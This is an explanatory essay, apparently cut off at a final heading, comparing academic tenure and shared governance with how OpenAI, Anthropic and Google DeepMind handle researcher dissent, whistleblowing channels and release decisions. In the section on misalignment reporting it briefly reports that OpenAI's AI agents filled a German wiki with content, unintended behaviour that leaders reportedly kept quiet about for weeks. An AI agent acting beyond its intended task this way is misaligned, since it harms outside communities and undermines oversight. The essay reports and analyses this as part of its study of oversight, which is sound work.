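# University shared governance as a model for researcher voice and dissent in frontier AI developers

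## How frontier AI developers employ researchers and decide releases

Under shared governance, a university's governing board, administration and faculty divide decisions according to responsibility and expertise. Professors elect a senate to represent them, and they also sit on the committees that decide on courses and appointments. A university can dismiss tenured professors only for a stated reason and after due process. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and employ many people who came from universities. These companies hire researchers on ordinary commercial terms, keep much of the work secret and leave decisions about releasing new models to their executives.

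Whether the university's arrangements could work in such a company depends on whether researchers can disagree with its leaders and keep their jobs, whether they can publish, and whether they have any share in the release decision, meaning the decision to make a model available outside the company or to widen its use. A company could allow some of these and not others. For example, it could protect critics from dismissal but ignore them, or give a committee of researchers a vote on releases but forbid its members to disclose the result.

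The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think their organisation is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). In an AI developer, researcher voice means influence on decisions through speaking, advising or voting. Hirschman was mostly interested in how exit and voice affect each other. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint more effective, but easy exit can also cause an organisation to lose its best critics, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first.

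AI researchers have unusually good options for leaving their employers. Rival companies want to hire them, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, will not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. On Hirschman's account, the ease of leaving gives executives a reason to listen to researchers they fear losing, but it also weakens dissent within a safety team when its most worried members keep resigning.

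### The terms of employment

Employment in the United States is usually at will, meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Forbidden reasons include discrimination and retaliation for certain reports to the authorities. The law generally does not stop an employer from firing a researcher merely for disagreeing with management about whether a model is ready for release, and the employer does not have to prove that the researcher did anything wrong.

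Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where an employee who has served a qualifying period can challenge a dismissal as unfair before a tribunal. Its British researchers therefore have somewhat more protection against dismissal than their colleagues in California. But they may find it harder to leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to paid non-compete terms of up to a year.

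Two kinds of contract term limit what researchers can say. A confidentiality agreement bars them from disclosing what they learned at work, including evidence that would support a criticism, and it normally outlasts the job. OpenAI (2026), in its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. Alongside confidentiality agreements, companies use publication review to approve, change, delay or refuse their researchers' papers. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer, often after the researcher has left, and can cover opinions based entirely on public facts.

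Researchers at these companies receive much of their pay as shares or similar equity, which vests (becomes theirs) in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves ordinarily keeps the vested part and gives up the rest. For an early employee of a company whose value has multiplied, the vested part alone can be worth more than many years of salary, so any contract term that puts it at risk gives the company a lot of leverage over that employee.

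### The 2024 equity dispute at OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, declined to sign even though he expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

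Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from existing non-disparagement clauses unless they were mutual, though confidentiality duties stayed in force. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the departure papers.

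Altman's point that OpenAI never carried out the threat is relevant but limited, because a threat of this size deters people just by being in the contract. The ban on mentioning the agreement also affected outsiders. While it held, they could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

A month later, thirteen people, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter that turned the complaint into demands on the whole industry, The Verge reported. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who formerly worked at Google, endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies to stop writing and enforcing non-disparagement clauses, create a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, and not retaliate against those who do.

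In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's agreements, like OpenAI's, had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety commitments, Anthropic promised that no future non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

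Frontier developers have done less to meet the demand for public criticism than the demand for reporting channels. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first of them to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises employees of AI companies. AIWI noted that Anthropic had since published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026. The treatment DeepMind's researchers can expect if they object therefore depends mostly on general employment law and on documents that outsiders cannot read.

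AIWI also warned that a published internal policy gives employees rights they can enforce in court only if the company says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Standard at-will terms usually preserve the employer's full discretion. A researcher at OpenAI thus has a written promise of no retaliation, but their contract probably lets the company dismiss them anyway. Unless a statute also protects the researcher, the promise depends on the company's good faith.

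### Who decides a release at OpenAI

The outline of OpenAI's decision-making chain dates from December 2023, when the company adopted a trial version of its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, OpenAI would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and limit their deployment or further development according to the level of risk. A Preparedness team and a new Safety Advisory Group would oversee the safety measures.

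The April 2025 version defines the roles more exactly. Staff test the model and propose safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, which has the most technical knowledge in the chain and is made up of senior people from different parts of the company, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision, including any decision to tolerate the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process.

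When OpenAI set up that committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it, so he was in effect helping to review his own decisions. OpenAI also gave seats to five of its technical and policy experts, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards before reporting to the full board.

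*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described the committee in late 2025 as a panel of four with authority to halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other three members also sat on the board. Altman and the staff experts had left the panel. OpenAI's researchers had seats on the committee when it could only advise, but they have none now that it can stop a release. This is defensible, since people who report to the chief executive are badly placed to overrule that person, but it is the reverse of what a university would do with a body that judges technical work.

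The committee's power in practice is hard to judge. Kolter told O'Brien that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than a power to halt them. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, outsiders cannot tell whether it saw no need to or was unwilling.

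The committee has some support from outside the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a condition of letting OpenAI reorganise itself as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI promised to put safety and security before financial considerations in such decisions. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and may attend every meeting of the company's board, but he is not a member of it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but that they might also never be put into practice.

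Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, also put him on its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

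In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but warned that these figures were subjective. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour they can verify.

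The appointment puts an alarmed and expert researcher among the people who can stop a release, which is much more than most employees achieve by objecting. But the board chose Christiano, and OpenAI's researchers cannot recall him. He does not have to tell them what he does there, and if he objects to a release and is overruled, the confidentiality that Kolter cited would presumably cover that too.

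The role of OpenAI's "Mission Advisory Council" is unclear. In an October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group that they held oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI. OpenAI had just dismissed the three safety researchers, for outspokenness in their account and for mishandling sensitive information in the company's (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Their letter does not name the Council's members or describe its powers. The Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 does not list the Council among the bodies that can receive a safety concern, so the Council may be newer than the policy or may stand outside the formal route. Its name suggests that it advises, and neither document gives grounds for counting it as a body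 that can decide on a release or block one.

### Who decides a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's chain of decision is shorter and is set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Under the October 2024 version, staff test the model and report on whether it has come near a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company has said it needs stronger protection. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, and these two decide. They may first ask for comments from inside and outside the company, and Anthropic wrote that they would probably do so when the stakes were high.

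If they choose to go ahead, they must share the decision before the release with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Under that version of the policy, neither body votes on individual releases. The board could still overrule the chief executive, as any company's board can, and the Trust could in time change the board, but these general means of company control are slow.

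The board and the Trust receive the report with the comments that the executives have gathered. An employee whom the executives consulted can therefore put a written objection before the directors without bypassing a superior. But employees have no right to be consulted, and the policy does not require the executives to answer an objection.

Researchers at both companies thus supply the evidence and sometimes the advice, but have no formal power to decide. They still have informal influence, because the companies depend heavily on a few hundred specialists. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to reconstruct a dispute in which staff pressure made Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, retreat. Lovely's account starts on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post on AI policy. Korbak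 and colleagues also count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Such collective pressure can move executives on some matters, but it depends on numbers, publicity and the executives' fear of losing people, none of which a lone researcher with an unpopular worry about a particular model can rely on.

### Reporting a concern from inside

Researchers at OpenAI can raise concerns through internal reporting channels, including the Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024 and takes anonymous reports at any hour. The company's January 2026 policy builds on this service and has separate tracks for reports of misconduct and for what the company calls AI Safety Concerns.

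Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, or a danger to health and safety in the workplace. The company investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge each report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest and assign an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether a breach occurred. The person who made the report should hear back within 30 days. For some matters, including retaliation, the company may check again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

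An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith belief that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include a gap in testing, weak safeguards against misuse, or a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns first in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, an employee can go to the Compliance team, which reviews the concern with subject experts. The policy sets no deadlines for this review, and OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation.

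The aim is to establish whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. Compliance can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take no further action if it concludes that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involves the right people.

This is a test of procedure. Suppose a researcher believes a model is unsafe, the Safety Advisory Group has heard the argument, and the chief executive decides to release the model anyway. By this test, the right person has decided with sufficient information, so the process has nothing to correct, even if the researcher is right. OpenAI is fairly open about this, asking employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision followed from good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did,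 OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

Much can depend on how a report is classified. The company treats an intentional violation of its policy on AI safety as misconduct and assigns an investigator. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among the AI Safety Concerns, which it reviews instead. Intent presumably separates the two, but an employee who notices a skipped test will seldom know at the outset whether someone skipped it on purpose.

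AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations on the earlier version, and that the policy had grown from three pages to thirteen. It also listed gaps that would most affect a dissenting researcher. It found no appeal, no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives. Employees may go to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions protection for public disclosure, including to the press, only in its European Union appendix. That protection applies in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or nobody acted on a report in time.

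Anthropic's arrangement is narrower. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches of the policy, and complaints about that officer's conduct go to a board member. The channel does not cover objections that the policy is too weak.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI added a channel for reporting misalignment, which is behaviour by a model that departs from what its developers intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, and OpenAI published six reports of it alongside the framework. The company had promised a framework after confirming that its AI agents had filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had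 known of the incident for weeks and kept quiet. The article also noted that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fitted neither category well.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's procedure for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, typically of complex cases that involve other companies, take longer. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details in any of these cases, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice while the work continues. An employee who wants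 an incident disclosed and is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

For researchers this is an improvement on the January policy. Colleagues who understand the evidence examine the case, and the presumption favours publication even when an incident's importance is uncertain. There are also deadlines, which are OpenAI's own voluntary targets. They are an ambitious change of pace, given that the earliest of the six incidents in September dated from the previous October. However, the appeal ends with senior leadership, the same people who, according to Reuters, had held back the wiki incident. Fried and Sabin describe no further appeal to the Safety and Security Committee or to anyone outside the company, such as the embedded assessors (outside evaluators with access to a developer's models and practices) whom OpenAI had promised to admit that same month.

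## How universities protect dissent and share decisions

At American universities, a board of trustees makes the final decisions, much as the leaders of an AI company do. But the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which professors founded in 1915, recommends that a university not dismiss a professor without offering a hearing before elected colleagues, and that a president who rejects the colleagues' finding explain why in writing. These recommendations bind a university only if it writes them into its own regulations or contracts, as many have.

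### Freedom for a profession

A committee under Edwin Seligman, an economist at Columbia University, wrote the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. The committee received eleven complaints about dismissals in its first year and could investigate only some of them. Its members thought social scientists were most at risk. Trustees of private universities tended to have large business interests, which an economist's conclusions might offend, while state universities depended on legislators for money.

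The committee first considered whom trustees answer to. In its view, a church or a manufacturer may pay for a school that teaches a fixed doctrine, and the school's trustees may insist on that doctrine as long as they do not present the school as a place of free inquiry. But a university that asks the general public for money and support holds a public trust, so its trustees have no moral right to control what professors conclude. The committee compared professors to federal judges, whom the U.S. president appoints but cannot tell how to rule. Nobody assumes that the president agrees with every ruling.

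By this test, an AI company looks like the manufacturer's school, since investors pay for it and expect a return. The answer is less clear for OpenAI and Anthropic, which tell the public they exist to benefit humanity.

The committee claimed academic freedom for the profession, "not the absolute freedom of utterance of the individual scholar". Scholars earn protection by reaching their conclusions through competent and sincere inquiry, and other scholars should judge whether a colleague has done so. Trustees could decide whether a professor had habitually neglected assigned duties or done something gravely immoral, but not whether the professor's opinions were sound, because trustees lacked the expertise and the public would suspect them of other motives.

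Academic freedom protects individual professors from their employer but leaves them answerable to their peers. An astronomer who taught that the sun goes round the earth could not claim the protection of academic freedom if other astronomers found the teaching incompetent. The committee accepted this consequence and warned that if professors would not remove incompetent colleagues, less qualified people would.

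Peers can also punish a colleague for holding an unpopular view that is right. The AAUP's *Academic Freedom as Democratization*, an essay on university government, cites the education scholar Nicole Rangel's interviews at three leading research universities with academics who had used their academic freedom in controversial ways. They described strong pressure not to "rock the boat", and many believed that doing so had hurt their promotion or job prospects. Some had left, or were thinking of leaving, because their own departments were so hostile. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the participants had already caused controversy, but they suggest that dissent is not made safe by having colleagues judge it instead of an executive.

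The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed with an association of colleges, turned these ideas into a list of rights. Professors may research and publish freely if they do their other work adequately, but they need an understanding with the university before doing research for money. They may discuss their subject freely in class. When they speak as citizens, the university should not censor or discipline them, but they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they are not speaking for the institution. Guidance from 1964 narrowed the last condition by establishing that a university cannot dismiss a professor for an opinion expressed as a citizen unless the opinion clearly shows that the professor is unfit for the job.

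The AAUP's 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* explicitly recognizes professors' right as citizens to speak publicly about how their own university is run, including to criticize it. If a professor tells a newspaper that the president is ruining the engineering school, the university should not punish the professor, although defamation law still applies.

Tenure is supposed to make these freedoms safe to use. Under the AAUP's 1940 statement, professors serve a probationary period of at most seven years. After that, they should keep their posts until retirement unless the university faces a financial emergency or shows adequate cause for dismissal, meaning a stated ground tied to fitness for the job. The statement also defends tenure as economic security that attracts able people. The AAUP's 1915 committee wrote that professors would doubtless never earn as much as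 the more successful members of other professions, so universities had to offer security and independence instead. Frontier AI developers offer roughly the opposite, very high pay with little formal security.

### Who decides what

Tenure by itself gives a professor no share in the university's decisions. The 1966 statement makes the case for that share. The AAUP wrote it with the American Council on Education (an association of universities) and the Association of Governing Boards (which represents trustees). Those two organizations commended the statement to their members, but only the AAUP adopted it.

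Under the statement, the faculty has primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, research and the parts of student life that relate to education. It also has primary responsibility for faculty appointments, promotions, tenure and dismissals. The faculty sets the requirements for degrees and decides when students have met them. The president runs the administration, manages a large area of non-academic work and takes the lead in planning. The board looks after the endowment, raises money and is nearly always the final legal authority.

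The board, president and faculty share responsibility for some matters. They should try to agree on basic decisions about buildings, and each should have a voice in the budget. All three should also take part in any decision to make a major change to the size of the student body or the balance between programmes. The board and faculty should search for a new president together.

The AAUP has justified this division by arguing that the people directly responsible for work should have authority over it. Professors do the teaching and research, so their views on both should carry the most weight. The argument is partly about fairness to the people who do the job, but mostly about competence, because scholars have a working knowledge of their discipline that trustees generally lack.

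On matters within the faculty's primary responsibility, the board and president keep the power to say no, but under the AAUP's 1966 statement they should use it only in exceptional circumstances and give the faculty their reasons. The faculty should then have a chance to reconsider and reply. The wording on this reasoned override is stronger for appointments, tenure and dismissals, where the board and president should very seldom go against the faculty's judgement, and then only if they have a compelling case and explain it fully.

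The faculty therefore has no veto, and a board can refuse a degree programme or a promotion despite complaints. But the rule makes refusal harder, because leaders have to defend their reasons to people who know the subject. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, executives did not have to give such an explanation to an employee who objected to a release.

The statement does not define an exceptional circumstance or provide an outside body to enforce the rule. It also lists budgets, staffing limits, shortage of time and the policies of outside agencies as reasons a university may be unable to follow the faculty's advice, and a president who wants to ignore that advice can usually cite one of them.

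Professors take part in governance through meetings and committees at each level, from the department to the whole institution. Small colleges can hold meetings of the entire faculty, while larger ones usually rely on a senate, which can decide some matters on the faculty's behalf. The faculty should choose its own representatives by its own procedures. Where responsibilities overlap, the president has a duty to make sure that faculty views, including dissenting ones, reach the board.

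The AAUP's *In Defense of an Independent and Representative Faculty Voice* (2025) gives several reasons for having a senate, even though departments could in principle manage most academic business without one. General education courses and some research cross departmental boundaries. Departments compete for money, and a body that represents all of them can help settle their claims. A committee that judges alleged breaches of academic freedom also needs a wider body to set it up and oversee it. The AAUP wrote the report to defend senates while several states were restricting them by law, so it focuses on what they do well.

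### How a curriculum change moves through a university

Suppose a biology department wants all its students to take a statistics course. The exact process varies by university, but the AAUP's 1966 statement implies something like the following.

The department's professors debate the change and vote on it, either in a full meeting or through an elected committee. A faculty committee of the wider college or school reviews the proposal next, because mathematicians may have to teach the course and biology students will have less time for subjects outside their department. If the change affects requirements across the university, it then goes to the senate. By the time the president sees it, people who teach the subject have examined it at two or three levels, and the president and board normally endorse it. Many boards delegate such approvals and never discuss individual courses.

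The president may still object. If the objection is academic, for example that biologists do not need so much statistics, the reasoned override applies, so the president has to explain the refusal and the faculty can answer before the decision is final. If the objection is that the university cannot afford two more lecturers, the faculty is in a weaker position, because it has a voice in the budget but not primary responsibility for it. A president who dislikes a course on academic grounds may therefore find it easier to object to its cost.

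A proposal for a new degree in biostatistics would involve the leadership much earlier. It could alter the balance between the university's programmes, and under the 1966 statement the board, administration and faculty should all take part in such a decision before it is final.

### How a dismissal proceeds

The AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1957), last revised in 2023, set out a procedure that a university can copy into its own rules. Suppose a president believes a tenured chemist's research has become incompetent, while the chemist believes the real complaint is about a speech attacking the president.

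The administration must first discuss the matter with the chemist and look for a settlement. If that fails, an elected faculty committee makes informal inquiries. It may try to settle the dispute and may advise on whether to start dismissal proceedings, but the president can go ahead against its advice. The president or a delegate then writes a statement of charges specific enough for the chemist to answer. The charges must relate "directly and substantially" to the chemist's fitness as a teacher or researcher, and the university may not use dismissal to restrain academic freedom.

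The chemist keeps working in the meantime. The university may suspend the chemist or assign other duties only if staying on threatens immediate harm to someone, and it has to keep paying the salary.

A separate elected committee hears the case. Members with a bias or an interest in the outcome must withdraw, and each side may remove up to two members without giving a reason. The chemist receives the charges at least twenty days before the hearing, may bring a lawyer and an academic adviser, and can question the university's witnesses. The university must help the committee obtain documents and other evidence. Because the charge is incompetence, the committee must hear from qualified academics, who may come from other universities.

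The university has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard American courts use in some civil cases. It requires more than showing that a claim is probably true, but less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The committee has to base its findings only on the hearing record, so the president cannot win the case by speaking privately to the committee's chair.

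If the committee finds no adequate cause, it reports this to the president. A president who disagrees must give the committee and the chemist written reasons and a chance to respond before sending the case to the board. The committee may also find cause but recommend a lighter penalty.

The board then reviews the record and hears argument from both sides. It can uphold the committee's decision or send the case back with specific objections, in which case the committee reconsiders and takes new evidence if necessary. The board may make a final decision only after studying the committee's second answer. It can still dismiss the chemist, who would normally receive at least a year's salary or notice.

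Because the board has final authority, the procedure cannot guarantee the right result. But it makes a dismissal slow and well documented, and elected colleagues examine the evidence before anyone with power over the budget can end the case. This considerably deters a president who simply wants to silence a critic. According to the AAUP's 1958 standards for dismissal hearings, such cases should be rare in a healthy college.

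Some universities have put parts of this into binding rules. An archived regulation for Wisconsin's public universities required just cause for dismissal and made the administration prove it (Wisconsin Legislature, 1975). It also required decision-makers to respect academic freedom when judging whether just cause existed.

### What tenure does not protect

A tenured professor can lose their job without doing anything wrong. The AAUP's regulations allow a university to end tenured appointments in a financial exigency, defined as a severe crisis that threatens the academic integrity of the whole institution and that less drastic measures cannot solve. An elected faculty body should help decide whether such a crisis exists, and should see at least five years of audited accounts. In individual cases, the administration has to prove that the crisis is real. For three years, it also cannot replace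 a dismissed professor without first offering them the job back, which discourages presidents from using a budget crisis to replace people they dislike.

Universities can also close a programme for educational reasons. The faculty should have the main role in that decision, which should rest on a long-term view of the university's mission, not on a temporary fall in enrolment. The university must then try to find other suitable work for the affected professors, and retrain them if a reasonable period of training would help. If no position exists, it may end their appointments with severance pay.

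Professors have uneven protection against penalties short of dismissal. A severe penalty, such as suspension for a fixed period, requires the full hearing procedure. Before issuing a reprimand, the administration only has to notify the professor and listen to objections, though the professor can complain to an elected grievance committee afterwards. Much of what makes an academic job pleasant, such as a good laboratory or a light teaching load, falls outside tenure, so a university can make a critic's job worse without dismissing them.

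Tenure also does not cover administrative posts. A dean who disagrees with the president can lose the deanship but remain a professor. In an AI company, many of the researchers whose objections matter most lead teams or run evaluations. Protection modeled on tenure might keep these researchers employed but still let the company give their teams to someone else.

Professors still on probation have, in principle, the same academic freedom as their tenured colleagues, but much less protection. If the university declines to renew a contract and the professor suspects retaliation, the professor has to produce initial evidence of it before the university has to answer. The burden can also shift towards tenured professors. The AAUP's *Post-Tenure Review* warned that some schemes for regularly reviewing tenured staff would replace the test of incompetence with one of "unsatisfactory performance".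 Professors would then have to keep satisfying administrators, whereas usually they only have to meet the basic standards of their profession.

### The law behind academic freedom

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from governments but not from private employers, so a professor at a private university depends mainly on contract for protection. In the Louisiana case *Olivier v. Xavier University*, the court treated a private university's dismissal rules as an agreement with the force of law between the parties. The rules provided for written charges and an elected committee of three tenured professors, and they incorporated parts of the AAUP's 1958 procedure.

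Like private universities, AI companies have no constitutional duty to give researchers a fair hearing, but they could bind themselves to provide one in their employment contracts.

Public universities are part of the government, so their professors can also rely on the First Amendment. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York rules meant to keep supposed subversives out of teaching jobs. The Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" in a passage the AAUP quotes in its notes to the 1940 statement.

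*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) put that protection in doubt. A Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had retaliated against him for writing an internal memo that criticised the handling of a case. *Ninth Circuit Modifies, Broadens Ruling in Important Academic Freedom Case*, from the free-speech group FIRE, explains that the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect government employees from discipline for what they say as part of their jobs. Teaching and writing are a professor's job, so applying the rule to professors would leave unprotected the very work that academic freedom is supposed to cover. The court recognised this problem and expressly left open whether the rule applied to scholarship and teaching.

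Lower courts have mostly decided that the *Garcetti* rule does not apply to classroom teaching and academic writing at public universities. Seven federal appeals courts exempt both, according to a 2026 presentation from Florida State University. To be protected, exempt speech must still concern a matter of public interest, and the court then weighs the professor's interest in speaking against the university's interest in running itself.

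Two courts reached opposite results from that weighing in *Reges v. Cauce*. Stuart Reges, who teaches at the University of Washington, put a parody of the university's land acknowledgment, a statement recognising the Indigenous people who lived on a site, in a course syllabus. The university investigated and reprimanded him. A district court sided with the university because of the disruption the parody had caused. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in December 2025 and amended its opinion in May 2026. *Professor's Parody Was Protected Academic Speech*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, reports that the university had argued the syllabus was government speech, which it was entitled to control. The court found that Reges was speaking as a professor and not for the university. It also held that students' discomfort could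 not justify retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

Courts in some places have not settled whether classroom teaching at public universities is government speech. Two federal district judges in the south-east disagreed about this, in 2022 and 2025, according to the James G. Martin Center (2026), a conservative education policy group.

Criticism of how a university is run is closer to what a dissenting AI researcher would want to say, and its legal protection is even less certain. In *Jensen v. Brown*, which is on Duke Law's list of campus speech cases, the Ninth Circuit upheld a professor's right to criticise a college's academic standards. But in *Porter v. Board of Trustees of North Carolina State University* (2023), the Fourth Circuit refused to protect a professor who had objected at work to a proposed question about diversity on student evaluation forms. It held that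 the objection was part of the job and unrelated to the professor's own teaching or scholarship. On that reasoning, professors may have more legal protection for what they publish than for what they say in committee.

The U.S. Constitution gives professors no right to share in their university's decisions. Minnesota law required public colleges to "meet and confer" with their professional staff about policy, but where staff had a union, only the union's chosen representatives could attend. Twenty community college instructors who did not belong to the union sued. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to take part in their employer's policymaking. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged in the majority opinion that faculty involvement might be good academic policy. Professors' role in decisions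 depends on state law, contracts, the university's own rules and custom.

### How far practice matches principle

The best figures on how American universities make decisions come from a survey by the AAUP (2021). Hans-Joerg Tiede, its research director, drew a random sample of 585 institutions from about 1,400 four-year colleges and universities and sent a questionnaire to each one's senate chair or nearest equivalent. The response rate was 68 per cent, giving 396 respondents and a margin of error of up to 4.3 percentage points. For the period before the Covid-19 pandemic, Tiede asked how decisions were made in practice, because official rules can overstate either the board's authority or its commitment to sharing it.

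Respondents placed each kind of decision on a five-point scale. Under faculty dominance, professors decided more or less alone. Under faculty primacy, administrators took a meaningful part, but professors normally prevailed in a disagreement. The other three points were joint authority, administrative primacy and administrative dominance. The table shows the share of institutions that reported faculty primacy or dominance.

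| Decision | Faculty primacy or dominance (per cent of institutions) |
| --- | --- |
| Grades for individual students | 99 |
| Curriculum of a department or programme | 76 |
| Teaching assignments | 64 |
| Curriculum of the whole institution | 60 |
| How courses are delivered, including online | 36 |
| Creating new programmes | 31 |
| Undergraduate admissions standards | 11 |
| Intellectual property policy | 11 |

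Faculty have strong control over decisions within their department, less over decisions that affect the whole institution, and almost none over money. Administrators decided essentially alone on budgets at 63.3 per cent of institutions, on buildings at 71.8 per cent and on salary policy at 54 per cent. Professors had at least an equal say in choosing a dean at only 19 per cent. This pattern matters for AI developers because a release decision depends on technical judgement, as a curriculum does, but also determines the company's income.

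Tiede also compared the results with surveys from 1971 and 2001, which used a somewhat different scale. Professors had gained authority over local matters such as departmental courses, tenure and choosing department heads. Over the previous two decades, they had generally lost authority over new programmes, institution-wide curriculum and selecting deans.

These numbers come only from faculty leaders, and presidents might have described the same decisions differently. The results may also slightly overstate faculty influence, because Tiede replaced fifteen institutions that had nobody suitable to answer, and faculty influence was probably weak at those. The survey left out dismissals for cause, which are too rare for most senate chairs to describe a usual practice, so it cannot show how often universities follow the hearing procedure the AAUP recommends.

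Formal structures for shared governance are widespread. In a companion report on the same survey, the AAUP found that 89.3 per cent of institutions had a senate or council, up from 74.8 per cent in 2001. At 87.5 per cent of those institutions, the faculty elected all of its representatives. Direct access to the board was less common. About 64 per cent of institutions had a formal channel between faculty and board, and 21.2 per cent had professors as voting board members.

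Secrecy limits participation in universities too. Faculty representatives sat on the most recent presidential search committee at 88 per cent of institutions, but 40.1 per cent reported that the search had used confidentiality agreements. The AAUP objects to making confidentiality a condition of serving on governance bodies, except in personnel matters. Faculty cannot easily hold their representatives to account if the representatives cannot tell them what they have learned. An elected body of AI researchers would face this problem in most of its work.

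### The professors without tenure

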